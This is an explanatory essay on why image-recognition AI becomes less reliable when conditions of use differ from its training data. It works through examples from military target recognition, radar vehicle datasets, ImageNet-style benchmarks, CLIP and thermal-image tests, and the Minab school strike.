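# The Reliability of AI Systems Outside Their Training Data, and Trust in Their Outputs Where Lives Are at Stake

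## How a system learns to recognise things, and what reliability means for it

Machine-learning systems learn to recognise objects in images from examples. Engineers collect pictures, people label what each one shows, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. Such systems analyse medical scans, help steer cars and identify targets for armed forces. Their reliability depends largely on how closely the conditions of use resemble the examples, and that resemblance is hard to establish for a particular system in a particular place.

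In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition program that performed poorly when its sensor data changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while it reported about 90% confidence. He blamed the choice of training data, not the algorithm.

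This is an official's spoken account with no published data, so outsiders can't tell how many images the 25% is based on. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so it's also impossible to tell which change caused the poor result. The claim has become stronger in retelling. Air Force Times says the 25% arose "in real conditions", while Defense One describes only a change of data in a test. It's also unclear what Simpson counted as right, which matters a good deal.

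### From labelled images to a reported detection

Suppose engineers want a program that picks out missile launchers in aerial photographs. They begin with training data, say 10,000 small image patches, each labelled 1 for a launcher or 0 for anything else. They choose a model, now usually a neural network, which is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the pixels of a patch $x$, the formula returns a score $f_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Until the parameters are fitted to the training data, the scores don't indicate whether a patch shows a launcher.

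Fitting changes $\theta$ until the scores agree with the labels. A common measure of disagreement, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the score that the model gives to the correct label. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.61. The software averages the loss over a batch of patches, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the average, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like, as they would for older programs with hand-written rules.

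The training procedure rewards the use of anything in the pixels that separates the labels, whether or not it belongs to the object. In the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for over 25 years. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same type of network scored 99.1% on whole images, but that figure doesn't show how much the ground contributed.

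To turn scores into detections, someone has to choose a threshold, and the program reports a launcher wherever the score reaches it. A patch that scores 0.62 is reported at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and fitting the program can't determine that. Nothing in these steps guarantees that the score will match how often reports are right on unfamiliar inputs, so a program can report 90% and be right 25% of the time. Users still tend to read the score as the probability that a report is right.

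### Counting the errors

Say the finished program examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers (the numbers are invented).

| | Reported as a launcher | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Something else | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that the program reports, here 90/100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets, 45/900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of reported targets that are real, 90/135, or about 67%. *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct, (90 + 855)/1,000, or 94.5%.

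Accuracy is the figure people quote most, but it is the least informative one here. A program that never reported anything would be 90% accurate. Suppose the engineers raise the threshold, and the program now reports 70 launchers and, mistakenly, 9 other objects. Accuracy rises to 96.1% and precision to 89%, but the program misses 30 launchers instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the reports are used for.

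Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined objects that really are targets. Suppose the sensitivity stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, but the 100 launchers are among 9,900 other objects instead of 900. The program now produces 90 correct reports and 495 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 15% although the program itself hasn't changed.

Simpson's "accurate" could refer to more than one of these measures. If he meant precision, three in four of the program's reports identified something that wasn't a missile. If he meant sensitivity, the program missed three in four missiles, but its reports may have been correct. The difference matters a great deal to an officer deciding whether to act on a report.

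### What a test score predicts

The counts in such a table have to come from images that were not used to fit the model, because a network with millions of parameters can nearly memorise its examples. Engineers therefore set some labelled data aside as a test set. They often hold back another portion, the validation set, to choose between versions of the model. Shaya held back a tenth of the training images for validation and used each test set once. An engineer who tries fifty versions on the test set and keeps the best has in effect fitted the model to the test, and the winning score will be too high.

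Using a test score to predict performance in use assumes that training, test and operational inputs are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution, $P$. Training on inputs from the operational distribution gives the model a fair chance of doing well. Testing on inputs from that distribution makes the score a sound forecast, whether good or bad, because the error rate over many independent draws from $P$ approaches the error rate to expect on further draws. If the operational inputs come from some other distribution $Q$ (a distribution shift), the test score is still a good estimate of performance on $P$, but not of performance in use.

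Simpson's program shows that one of the two jobs can be done without the other. If the testers had randomly set aside some of the first sensor's data, both portions would have shown one missile at an oblique angle, and the program would presumably have passed. Somebody found the failure by trying data from a different source.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by the US scientific advisory body for the Department of the Air Force, makes the assumption a requirement. Measurements made on a dataset are valid for operations only if the data represent the defined operating conditions, that is, the places, sensors, weather, objects and opponents that the system will meet. The data should be sound, meaning that each sample is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the samples cover the range of possible inputs.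 The National Academies call completeness distinctly harder. Reviewers can inspect the samples they have, but not the ones that are missing.

Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya points out, and a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set. The test images are then not independent of the training images, and the test partly measures memory. ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, gives an idea of how much the split affects the score, because its makers divide the same 97,375 images in two ways. Shaya's network scored 90.8% with a random split, but 22.8% when it was trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones. The second split leaves fewer images for training, but that probably explains little of the drop, since the network scored 96.8% on held-back images from the scenes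 it had trained on.

### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

People use these words almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about military AI. Accuracy is an average over a test set, so it depends on the mix of images in the set. If nine tenths of the test images show open desert, where a program is right 99% of the time, and one tenth show woodland, where it is right 59% of the time, its accuracy is 95%, but a unit in woodland can expect it to be right only 59% of the time.

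Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Radar researchers have long tested for it by comparing performance under "standard" and "extended" operating conditions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, target configuration or sensor changes. One reason it gives is that models may rely on correlations that hold only within a particular dataset.

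Shaya's angle experiment is probably the closest measured counterpart to Simpson's story. It tested the effect of changing the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% on held-back images from that same angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57%, falling to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5%. Every network was trained on the same amount of data, 230 images per vehicle type, so quantity can't explain the decline, though Shaya allows that much larger collections might give different results. The 26% isn't comparable with Simpson's 25%, because the sensors, the objects and quite possibly the measure differ. Shaya counted wrong labels but did not measure confidence scores, so the experiment supports only the part of Simpson's account that concerns accuracy.

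A reliability claim states a failure rate, the conditions under which it holds, and the period over which it holds. For example, a claim might be that a program will make no more than one false launcher report per 100 flying hours, with a given sensor, over open desert in daylight, for the next six months. The stated conditions make up the system's operating domain, the circumstances in which it is meant to work. Deriving such a claim from a test score requires information that the test set doesn't contain, such as how many non-targets the program will examine per hour. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a program that examines 200 non-targets an hour produces two false reports an hour, or 200 in 100 hours, which is 200 times the limit in the example.

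The period matters because seasons turn, opponents change their camouflage, and engineers retrain the model. The National Academies treat a retrained model as a newer version that evaluators must assess again before it goes back into use, so earlier evidence doesn't carry over automatically. The figures given so far, Simpson's and Shaya's, measure accuracy, in some cases under changed conditions, but not reliability in the strict sense.

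### Detectors, decision support and autonomous weapons

The launcher program is a *narrow detector*, a model with a fixed list of classes and usually one kind of sensor. Sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision are good measures of its performance because each of its answers is clearly right or wrong.

A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or checks possible targets for people who decide whether to attack. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. According to Air Force Times, it classifies targets and recommends weapons, and Claude, a language model from Anthropic, is embedded in it to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Such a system may contain detectors, but it also contains maps, databases and models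 that take in images and text and produce prose. A table with four cells has no obvious place for a ranking or a paragraph of legal reasoning, so evaluators first have to decide what would count as an error. They also have to include the people who use the system, because an output does harm or good only through what somebody does with it.

An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is workable, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees no agreement on what the term means. Practice is also moving closer to what the definition covers. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes present systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where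 AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a system would be an autonomous weapon if its attacks went ahead unless the monitor stepped in, but not if they needed the monitor's approval. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The same fitted model could be used in any of these arrangements. Aero Center, a Ukrainian company, builds semi-autonomous drones with automatic targeting, and Air Force Times quotes its director as saying that the operator always commands the final strike. Removing the operator would not change the model's error rate, but more of its errors would end in an attack.

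### Stale records and missing examples

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200, most of them children. The official US targeting database still listed the site as a naval facility. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in a software tool not linked to that database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The account relies on unnamed people familiar with a Pentagon inquiry. In October, officials were planning to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

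Commentators often file Minab and Simpson's program together as cases of bad data, but the faults are different in kind. A reference database is something that people or software look things up in during operation. An entry in it makes a claim about one place, the claim can go out of date, and a clerk can correct it in a minute without touching any other entry. A flawless detector does nothing to prevent a strike on coordinates that come from a wrong entry. Training data, by contrast, have done their work before the system enters service. What remains of them is spread across the parameters, where there is no line to correct, and a gap in them affects every input of the neglected kind, wherever it turns up. The remedy is to collect the missing examples, refit the model and test it again. (The vocabulary doesn't help. Shaya calls a set of training images a "library", which sounds like something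 one consults.)

The faults also differ in how visible they are. Software can flag an old record by its date, but a gap in training data usually comes with no such flag. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays CNN's reporting, the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and commanders approved some of the strikes anyway.

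One system can involve both. Free Press Journal writes that some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to notice outdated intelligence by itself, while Palantir maintains that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. The Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts now hope for automated checks of target records against public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check is a simple lookup if it compares a record with a place name on a map, but it relies on learned perception if it has to recognise a school in a satellite image from its painted walls and football field. How well it does that will depend on which schools were in its training data.

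## Distribution shift: when the conditions of use differ from the data

Distribution shift takes several forms, which cause different problems, and a remedy for one is often useless against another. A program that learned to recognise schools from satellite images of the United States would probably come to rely on features such as baseball diamonds and rows of yellow buses, and could miss a school in Iran that had neither. In a country where soldiers have moved into school buildings, some of the buildings would no longer be schools, even though their roofs would look the same as before. If analysts ran the program over a whole province instead of one town, most of the buildings it examined would be houses and sheds, and false reports could outnumber correct ones.

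### The kinds of shift

Let $x$ stand for an input, such as an image patch, and $y$ for its correct label. The training data come from a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. After a shift, the inputs in use come from a different distribution, $q(x, y)$. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

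Here $p(x)$ is how often each image appears, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a given image shows, say, a launcher. The base rate of launchers is $p(y)$, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes the ways a launcher can look. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes each of the usual kinds of shift as a change in one factor while the factor paired with it stays the same.

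In *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't. If a radar looks down more steeply than the one that supplied the training data, the images change, but the correct label for a patch that shows a launcher is still "launcher". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a civilian example in which a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs has to sort cartoons. A model that had learned $p(y \mid x)$ perfectly would lose no accuracy, but real models do, because fitting makes them accurate mainly where there were plenty of examples. Accuracy can fall even when only the mix of familiar conditions changes. The program in the earlier example, which is far better over desert than over woodland, scores 95% when nine tenths of its images show desert, but only 79% when half of them do.

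In *label shift*, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ doesn't, so targets become rarer or more common but look the same. This happens when a military force uses a detector over a vehicle park and then over open country. It also happens when a hospital moves a program that reads chest X-rays from a specialist clinic, where many patients have tuberculosis, to routine screening, where few do. The definitions in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) make explicit that $p(y \mid x)$ also changes. When launchers become rare, a blurred patch that was probably a launcher before is now probably something else.

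In *concept shift*, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, although the images may not. If an army captures some of its enemy's tanks and puts them into service, a picture that used to mean "hostile" may now mean "friendly". *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a civilian example, a sudden change in loan policy. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and label. Collecting more of the old data doesn't help, since the old labels are now wrong.

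Whether the captured tanks cause a concept shift depends on what the labels describe. The label "T-72" is still correct after a tank is captured, but whether "hostile" is correct depends on facts that aren't in the picture and can change overnight. Labels for physical type are much safer in this respect, though they leave more for somebody else to decide.

Some changes fit two kinds. The credit-scoring paper lists rising wages as a covariate shift that slowly causes a model that rates people by income to fail. Higher incomes do change $p(x)$, but if somebody earning 40,000 were still as likely to repay as before, an accurate model would go on rating that person correctly. The model presumably fails because the likelihood of repayment at that income has changed, which is a change in $p(y \mid x)$ and therefore a concept shift. Simpson's missile program is also a mixed case. The new sensor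 and angle changed how a missile looked, and the switch from one missile to several may have changed how often the program met one.

The names describe which probabilities changed, not why. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a driverless car that takes a tunnel because the bridge on its route is closed. The detour can change what the camera sees, the mix of things the car has to recognise, or both.

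### The same detector at two base rates

Label shift is the kind of distribution shift whose effects are easiest to calculate. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and examines 100,000 objects in each of two places.

| | 1 object in 10 is a target | 1 object in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct reports (95% of targets) | 9,500 | 95 |
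| Other objects | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| False reports (1% of other objects) | 900 | 999 |
| Precision | 9,500/10,400, about 91% | 95/1,094, about 9% |

If $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A report multiplies the odds that an object is a target by $s/f$, which is 95 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 95 to 9, so the report is probably right, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 95 to 999, so it is probably wrong. To restore 91% precision at the lower base rate with the same sensitivity, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of 111, to about one false report for every 11,100 non-targets.

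Label shift is also the simplest to correct, because the detector doesn't need retraining. Suppose that when 1 object in 10 was a target, 90% of the patches with a certain score were targets, or odds of 9 to 1. When only 1 object in 1,000 is a target, the same score corresponds to odds of 81 to 999, or a probability of 7.5%. The correction takes one multiplication, but it requires knowing the new base rate. People searching for hidden launchers usually don't know that rate, because the number of launchers is part of what they are trying to find out.

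Pure label shift is also rare. Open country contains tractors, irrigation equipment and wrecks that the vehicle park didn't, so the false-positive rate is unlikely to stay at 1%. The drop from 91% to 9% comes from the change in base rate alone.

### What theory can promise

It would be useful to have a formula that took a test score and a description of the new conditions and returned the error rate to expect. The best-known attempt is a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) restates it in essentially this form:

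$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda$$

$S$ is the source domain, where the training data come from, and $T$ is the target domain, where the model is used. A model's error in the target domain is at most the sum of its error in the source domain, a distance between the two domains, and the error of the model that does best on both domains together.

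The distance depends on the family of models $\mathcal{H}$ from which training picks one. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of inputs from $S$ and some fraction of inputs from $T$. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models in the family. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of error on $S$ and error on $T$ that any single model in the family achieves, and $h^*$ is the model that achieves it.

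The proof starts from the fact that, in the domain of use, the trained model $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most their rate in the training domain plus half the distance between the domains. In the training domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the error rates of $h^*$ in the two domains.

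The bound rarely gives a usable number. Neural networks are flexible enough to tell desert images from woodland images, so some pairs of networks agree on nearly all the desert images and disagree on nearly all the woodland ones. Half the distance is then close to 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error will be no more than about 100%. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labelled examples from the conditions of use, and anybody who had enough of those could measure the model's error directly. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) makes the related criticism that bounds of this type limit how far accuracy can move but don't predict where it will end up. There is also no better formula for the general case. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) says that guarantees need restrictions on how the domains differ.

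Engineers have tried to reduce the distance between domains by training a network to represent both alike. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case where the lowest joint error on such a network's features was much higher than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. Reducing the distance had apparently increased the joint error.

The bound is more useful for working out what has gone wrong. With the captured tanks, the images are unchanged, so the distance is zero and $\lambda$ accounts for all the added error. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that when $\lambda$ is large, no model does well in both domains, and training on the old domain can't produce a good model for the new one. When $\lambda$ is small and the distance is large, a good model exists, but the training data weren't enough to find it.

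Some researchers want to use distances as an alarm instead. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) proposes measuring how far incoming images are from the training images and handing control to a person when the distance exceeds a threshold, which engineers would find by experiment. The paper demonstrates this on a toy image task, and a threshold that suits one kind of shift may not suit another. Measuring distances between images also can't detect the captured tanks.

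### Image benchmarks

Theory doesn't supply the numbers, so researchers have had to measure them. For years the standard test in computer vision was ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and test photographs from the same sources. Starting in 2019, several groups built test sets that differed from it. The results below are for models from that period.

ImageNet-V2 differs least from the original ImageNet data. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs of the same classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles, such as a chair lying on its back. The ObjectNet paper reports a drop of 40 to 45 points. For ImageNet-C, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich added 15 kinds of artificial damage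 to ordinary test photographs, including noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from about 76% on the undamaged photographs to an average of about 39% on the damaged ones.

WILDS (2021) collects distribution shifts that arise in actual uses. In one of its tests, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another, where the staining and imaging differ. Another tests models on images from wildlife cameras in new places. A third uses satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and test data from 2016 to 2018, and scores a model only by its accuracy in the region where it does worst. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

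### Whether a better test score carries over

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar and on shifted data. They plotted one accuracy against the other, rescaling the axes to stretch out scores near 0% and 100%. For most shifts, the models fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the rescaled scores for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it.

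This "accuracy on the line" helps in choosing between two models, because the one with the higher test score will usually also do better after the shift. It is less helpful for estimating an error rate, because each shift has its own line, and finding it requires testing models on labelled data from the new conditions. The line can also depend on the training method. On the wildlife camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

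Later work has found conditions under which the line slopes downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images. They tied the type of object to the geographic region, so that region became a misleading clue, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised the training set completely, those that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on shifted data. The usual upward line returned when the labels were clean and, more weakly, when training stopped before the models had memorised everything.

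The explanation is roughly that a network can't get a wrong label from the object itself, so to memorise one it has to use irrelevant details of the image. This does little harm on familiar data, but it causes errors when a shift changes those details. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear classifiers: if the shift pushes against the irrelevant features and the model's margins are small, the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses. More data doesn't fix the problem and can make it worse, because if the share of wrong labels stays constant, a larger dataset has more of them to memorise.

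A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the misleading clue was planted, so this shows what can happen but not how often. Still, the people who label military images often can't visit the site to check, and Shaya's work on the MSTAR radar images shows that misleading clues occur in military data without anybody planting them.

### Radar images of vehicles

In MSTAR's standard conditions, the training images show the vehicles from 17 degrees above the horizontal and the test images show them from 15. Networks score about 99% under this small change. Results under harder conditions were often encouraging too. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, gives an average of 98.15% for methods trained at 17 degrees and tested at 30, but only 76.32% at 45. The network in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) scored 94.01% at 30 degrees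 and 98.36% on vehicles in changed configurations.

These tests were easier than they sound. The usual 30-degree test has only four classes of vehicle, according to *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The surroundings also hardly vary. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of the public MSTAR images come from the same location. Because most of the vehicles can be identified from the ground alone, some of the apparent robustness may have come from recognizing the ground rather than the vehicles.

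Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to remove some of these favorable conditions. They used drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland and two kinds of open ground, then tested ten recognition methods, changing one condition at a time.

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy among ten methods |
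|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation | 84.6% |
| Steeper angles (trained at 15°, tested at 30–60°) | 43.1% |
| New scenes (trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland) | 33.6% |
| New sides of the vehicle (trained on 60° of the circle, tested on the other 300°) | 29.0% |

The best scores were 84.6% on the polarisation test and 43.1% on the steeper-angle test, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Both tests had exactly the same number of training images, so a shortage of images doesn't explain the difference. The kind of change matters far more than the mere presence of one, so a claim that a system is "robust" means little without a list of the conditions.

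The same results can be used to test accuracy on the line. Across the ten methods, scores on the random split correlate fairly well with scores at steeper angles, at about 0.8 when calculated from the published figures. For new scenes the correlation is about 0.02, which is effectively zero. The method with the best score on the random split got 19.5% in new scenes, while the method that did best in new scenes scored only 89.1% on the random split. Ten methods is a small sample, but an army that chose the one with the best ordinary test score would have got a method poorly suited to a city.

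Shaya's experiments partly explain why accuracy falls in new scenes. A network that saw only the ground around each vehicle identified 75.6% of vehicles in the training scenes but 6.9% in new ones. When Shaya showed only the vehicle, accuracy in new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. The ground had therefore reduced accuracy, but removing it recovered only a little of what was lost in the shift to new scenes. Liu and colleagues describe other causes, such as buildings whose shadows hide vehicles and trees whose echoes overlap with those of the vehicles.

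In the Ben-David bound, this case has a large distance and probably a small $\lambda$. Networks trained on all the scenes recognise the vehicles very well, so a good joint model exists, and training on images from the new scenes should solve much of the problem. But those images are hard to collect. ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years, even though its makers could park the vehicles wherever they liked. Adding variety also requires adding images. When Shaya held the number of images constant and spread them over more angles, accuracy at a new angle 15 degrees away didn't improve (57.9% with one training angle, 56.3% with three).

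### Whether very large training sets have solved the problem

Many people in the field would say that results like these reflect small datasets, and that models trained on hundreds of millions of images have largely overcome the problem. This argument assumes that web-scale data are varied enough for a model to learn features that work in almost any conditions. It also assumes that tests such as ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of ImageNet classes, present conditions the model didn't see in training, and that success on those tests carries over to the inputs that matter in practice.

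The evidence usually comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and it classifies a picture by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", matches best. It did remarkably well on drawings and other unusual renditions, where older networks trained on ImageNet did badly. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this was because CLIP's training data contained near-copies of the test images. The researchers retrained CLIP on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, after removing every image that resembled a test image more closely than anything in ImageNet did. Performance fell only slightly on the corresponding tests, so near-copies clearly weren't the main reason for CLIP's success. Similarity still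 mattered for individual pictures, since CLIP had recognised 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024), by several of the same researchers, shows that the 2023 experiment removed sketches that looked like the test sketches but left in around 12 million other renditions (drawings, paintings and the like). The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train a program that sorted the rest. At least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions. When the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on drawings. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of coping with new conditions.

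"Illusion" is a little strong. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the styles of image CLIP trained on and found that a greater variety helped it with styles it hadn't seen, although it sometimes failed on particular ones. And a user who needs a program to recognise drawings doesn't care whether it generalised to them or had already seen 16 million. The second premise fails because the tests were not new conditions for CLIP, so they can't show how it would do in conditions that were. When a developer keeps a model's training data secret, outsiders often can't tell whether a test has measured performance in new conditions or familiar ones.

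For military use, the size of the training set matters less than whether it contains the right sort of images. The web has many drawings of dogs but presumably very few radar images of foreign launchers seen from above. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with one pretrained on ordinary photographs. SARATR-X scored 16.8% in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, against 22.8% for the other network. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of a similar rival, so the ranking isn't settled, but it did badly in both studies. It also relied more on the ground around the vehicles. With the vehicles hidden, it beat the photograph-trained network by 4 to 6 points under ordinary test conditions. These results suggest that radar pretraining at the scale now publicly available isn't enough, though they aren't a fair test of the claim about scale, since 180,000 images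 is tiny by web standards.

*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models on thermal images, using about 55,000 questions. It covered 25 vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Most of the newer ones could tell a thermal image from an ordinary photograph almost perfectly. Counting people in road scenes was harder, and the best general-purpose open model was off by 2.84 people on average, compared with 1.73 for human annotators. Some models gave stock answers when they couldn't read the image. One often answered that there were 11 people, and a couple sometimes gave a person's temperature as 37°C whatever the image showed.

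Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail at reasoning about temperature, but their figures for the strongest one are more mixed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 74% of the time when asked to compare temperatures, such as which of two people had the warmer forehead, while humans were right 84% of the time. It beat the humans at reading the temperature of a marked point, with an average error of 1.86°C against their 2.73°C. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average error of 3.26°C. So the best general models can now cope with an unusual sensor, and they are improving quickly, though reading temperatures off a colour scale is very different from telling a launcher from a lorry at night.

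Shrivastava and colleagues also gave a small open model, Qwen-VL 2.5, extra training on thermal images. Its average counting error fell from 3.55 people to 1.85, almost the human level and well below that of open models several times its size. The training helped much less with the two-person comparison, where accuracy rose from 44% to 58% and guessing gives 50%.

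## Coverage gaps: conditions that the data do not contain

A detector can fail in service even when its training images come from the same distribution as the images it is used on. Suppose each aerial image from that distribution has a 1 in 20,000 chance of showing a launcher under a snow-covered net. The chance that a training set of 10,000 images contains no such launcher is $(1 - 1/20{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 61%. Missing every one of these launchers lowers the detector's accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points, so its test score will look much the same. But a unit that processes a million images a year will have about 50 that show one.

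The snowy net is a *coverage gap*, a part of the operating domain for which the training or test data have too few examples or none. If only the test set lacks snowy nets, the program may cope with them well, but the test won't show whether it does. If only the training set lacks them, the test should expose the fault. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets will often leave the same gap in both.

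A gap exists only relative to a stated operating domain. Training data without snow have no gap if the program is meant for the desert in summer, but they do if an army then uses it in a snowy region. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which people understand a system. It also describes how users take weapons beyond their original purpose. Designers made the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for stationary targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. If crews find a new use for a learned detector, its training data do not change to cover that use.

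A shift often creates a gap by moving a system into conditions with few training examples, but either can occur without the other. When a detector moves from a vehicle park to open country, the base rate shifts, but there is no gap if the training data contain many examples of everything found there. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses a lottery to illustrate a gap without a shift in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Somebody who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably see no grand prize, because the odds are 1 in 292 million, even though every ticket came from the right lottery.

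The missing case can also be a new combination of familiar things. At a stop sign on a fixed pole, a driver stops and then goes on, even if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole. If a road worker is holding the pole, the driver has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman points out that any respectable training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not have enough examples of the difference between these two situations.

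Alarms that measure how far an input lies from the training data can miss conditions that the data do not contain. *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* points out that some situations developers never met come from a change in how the system itself behaves, while sensor readings over time keep their usual distribution. Detectors that look for a shift in that distribution are poorly suited to finding these situations.

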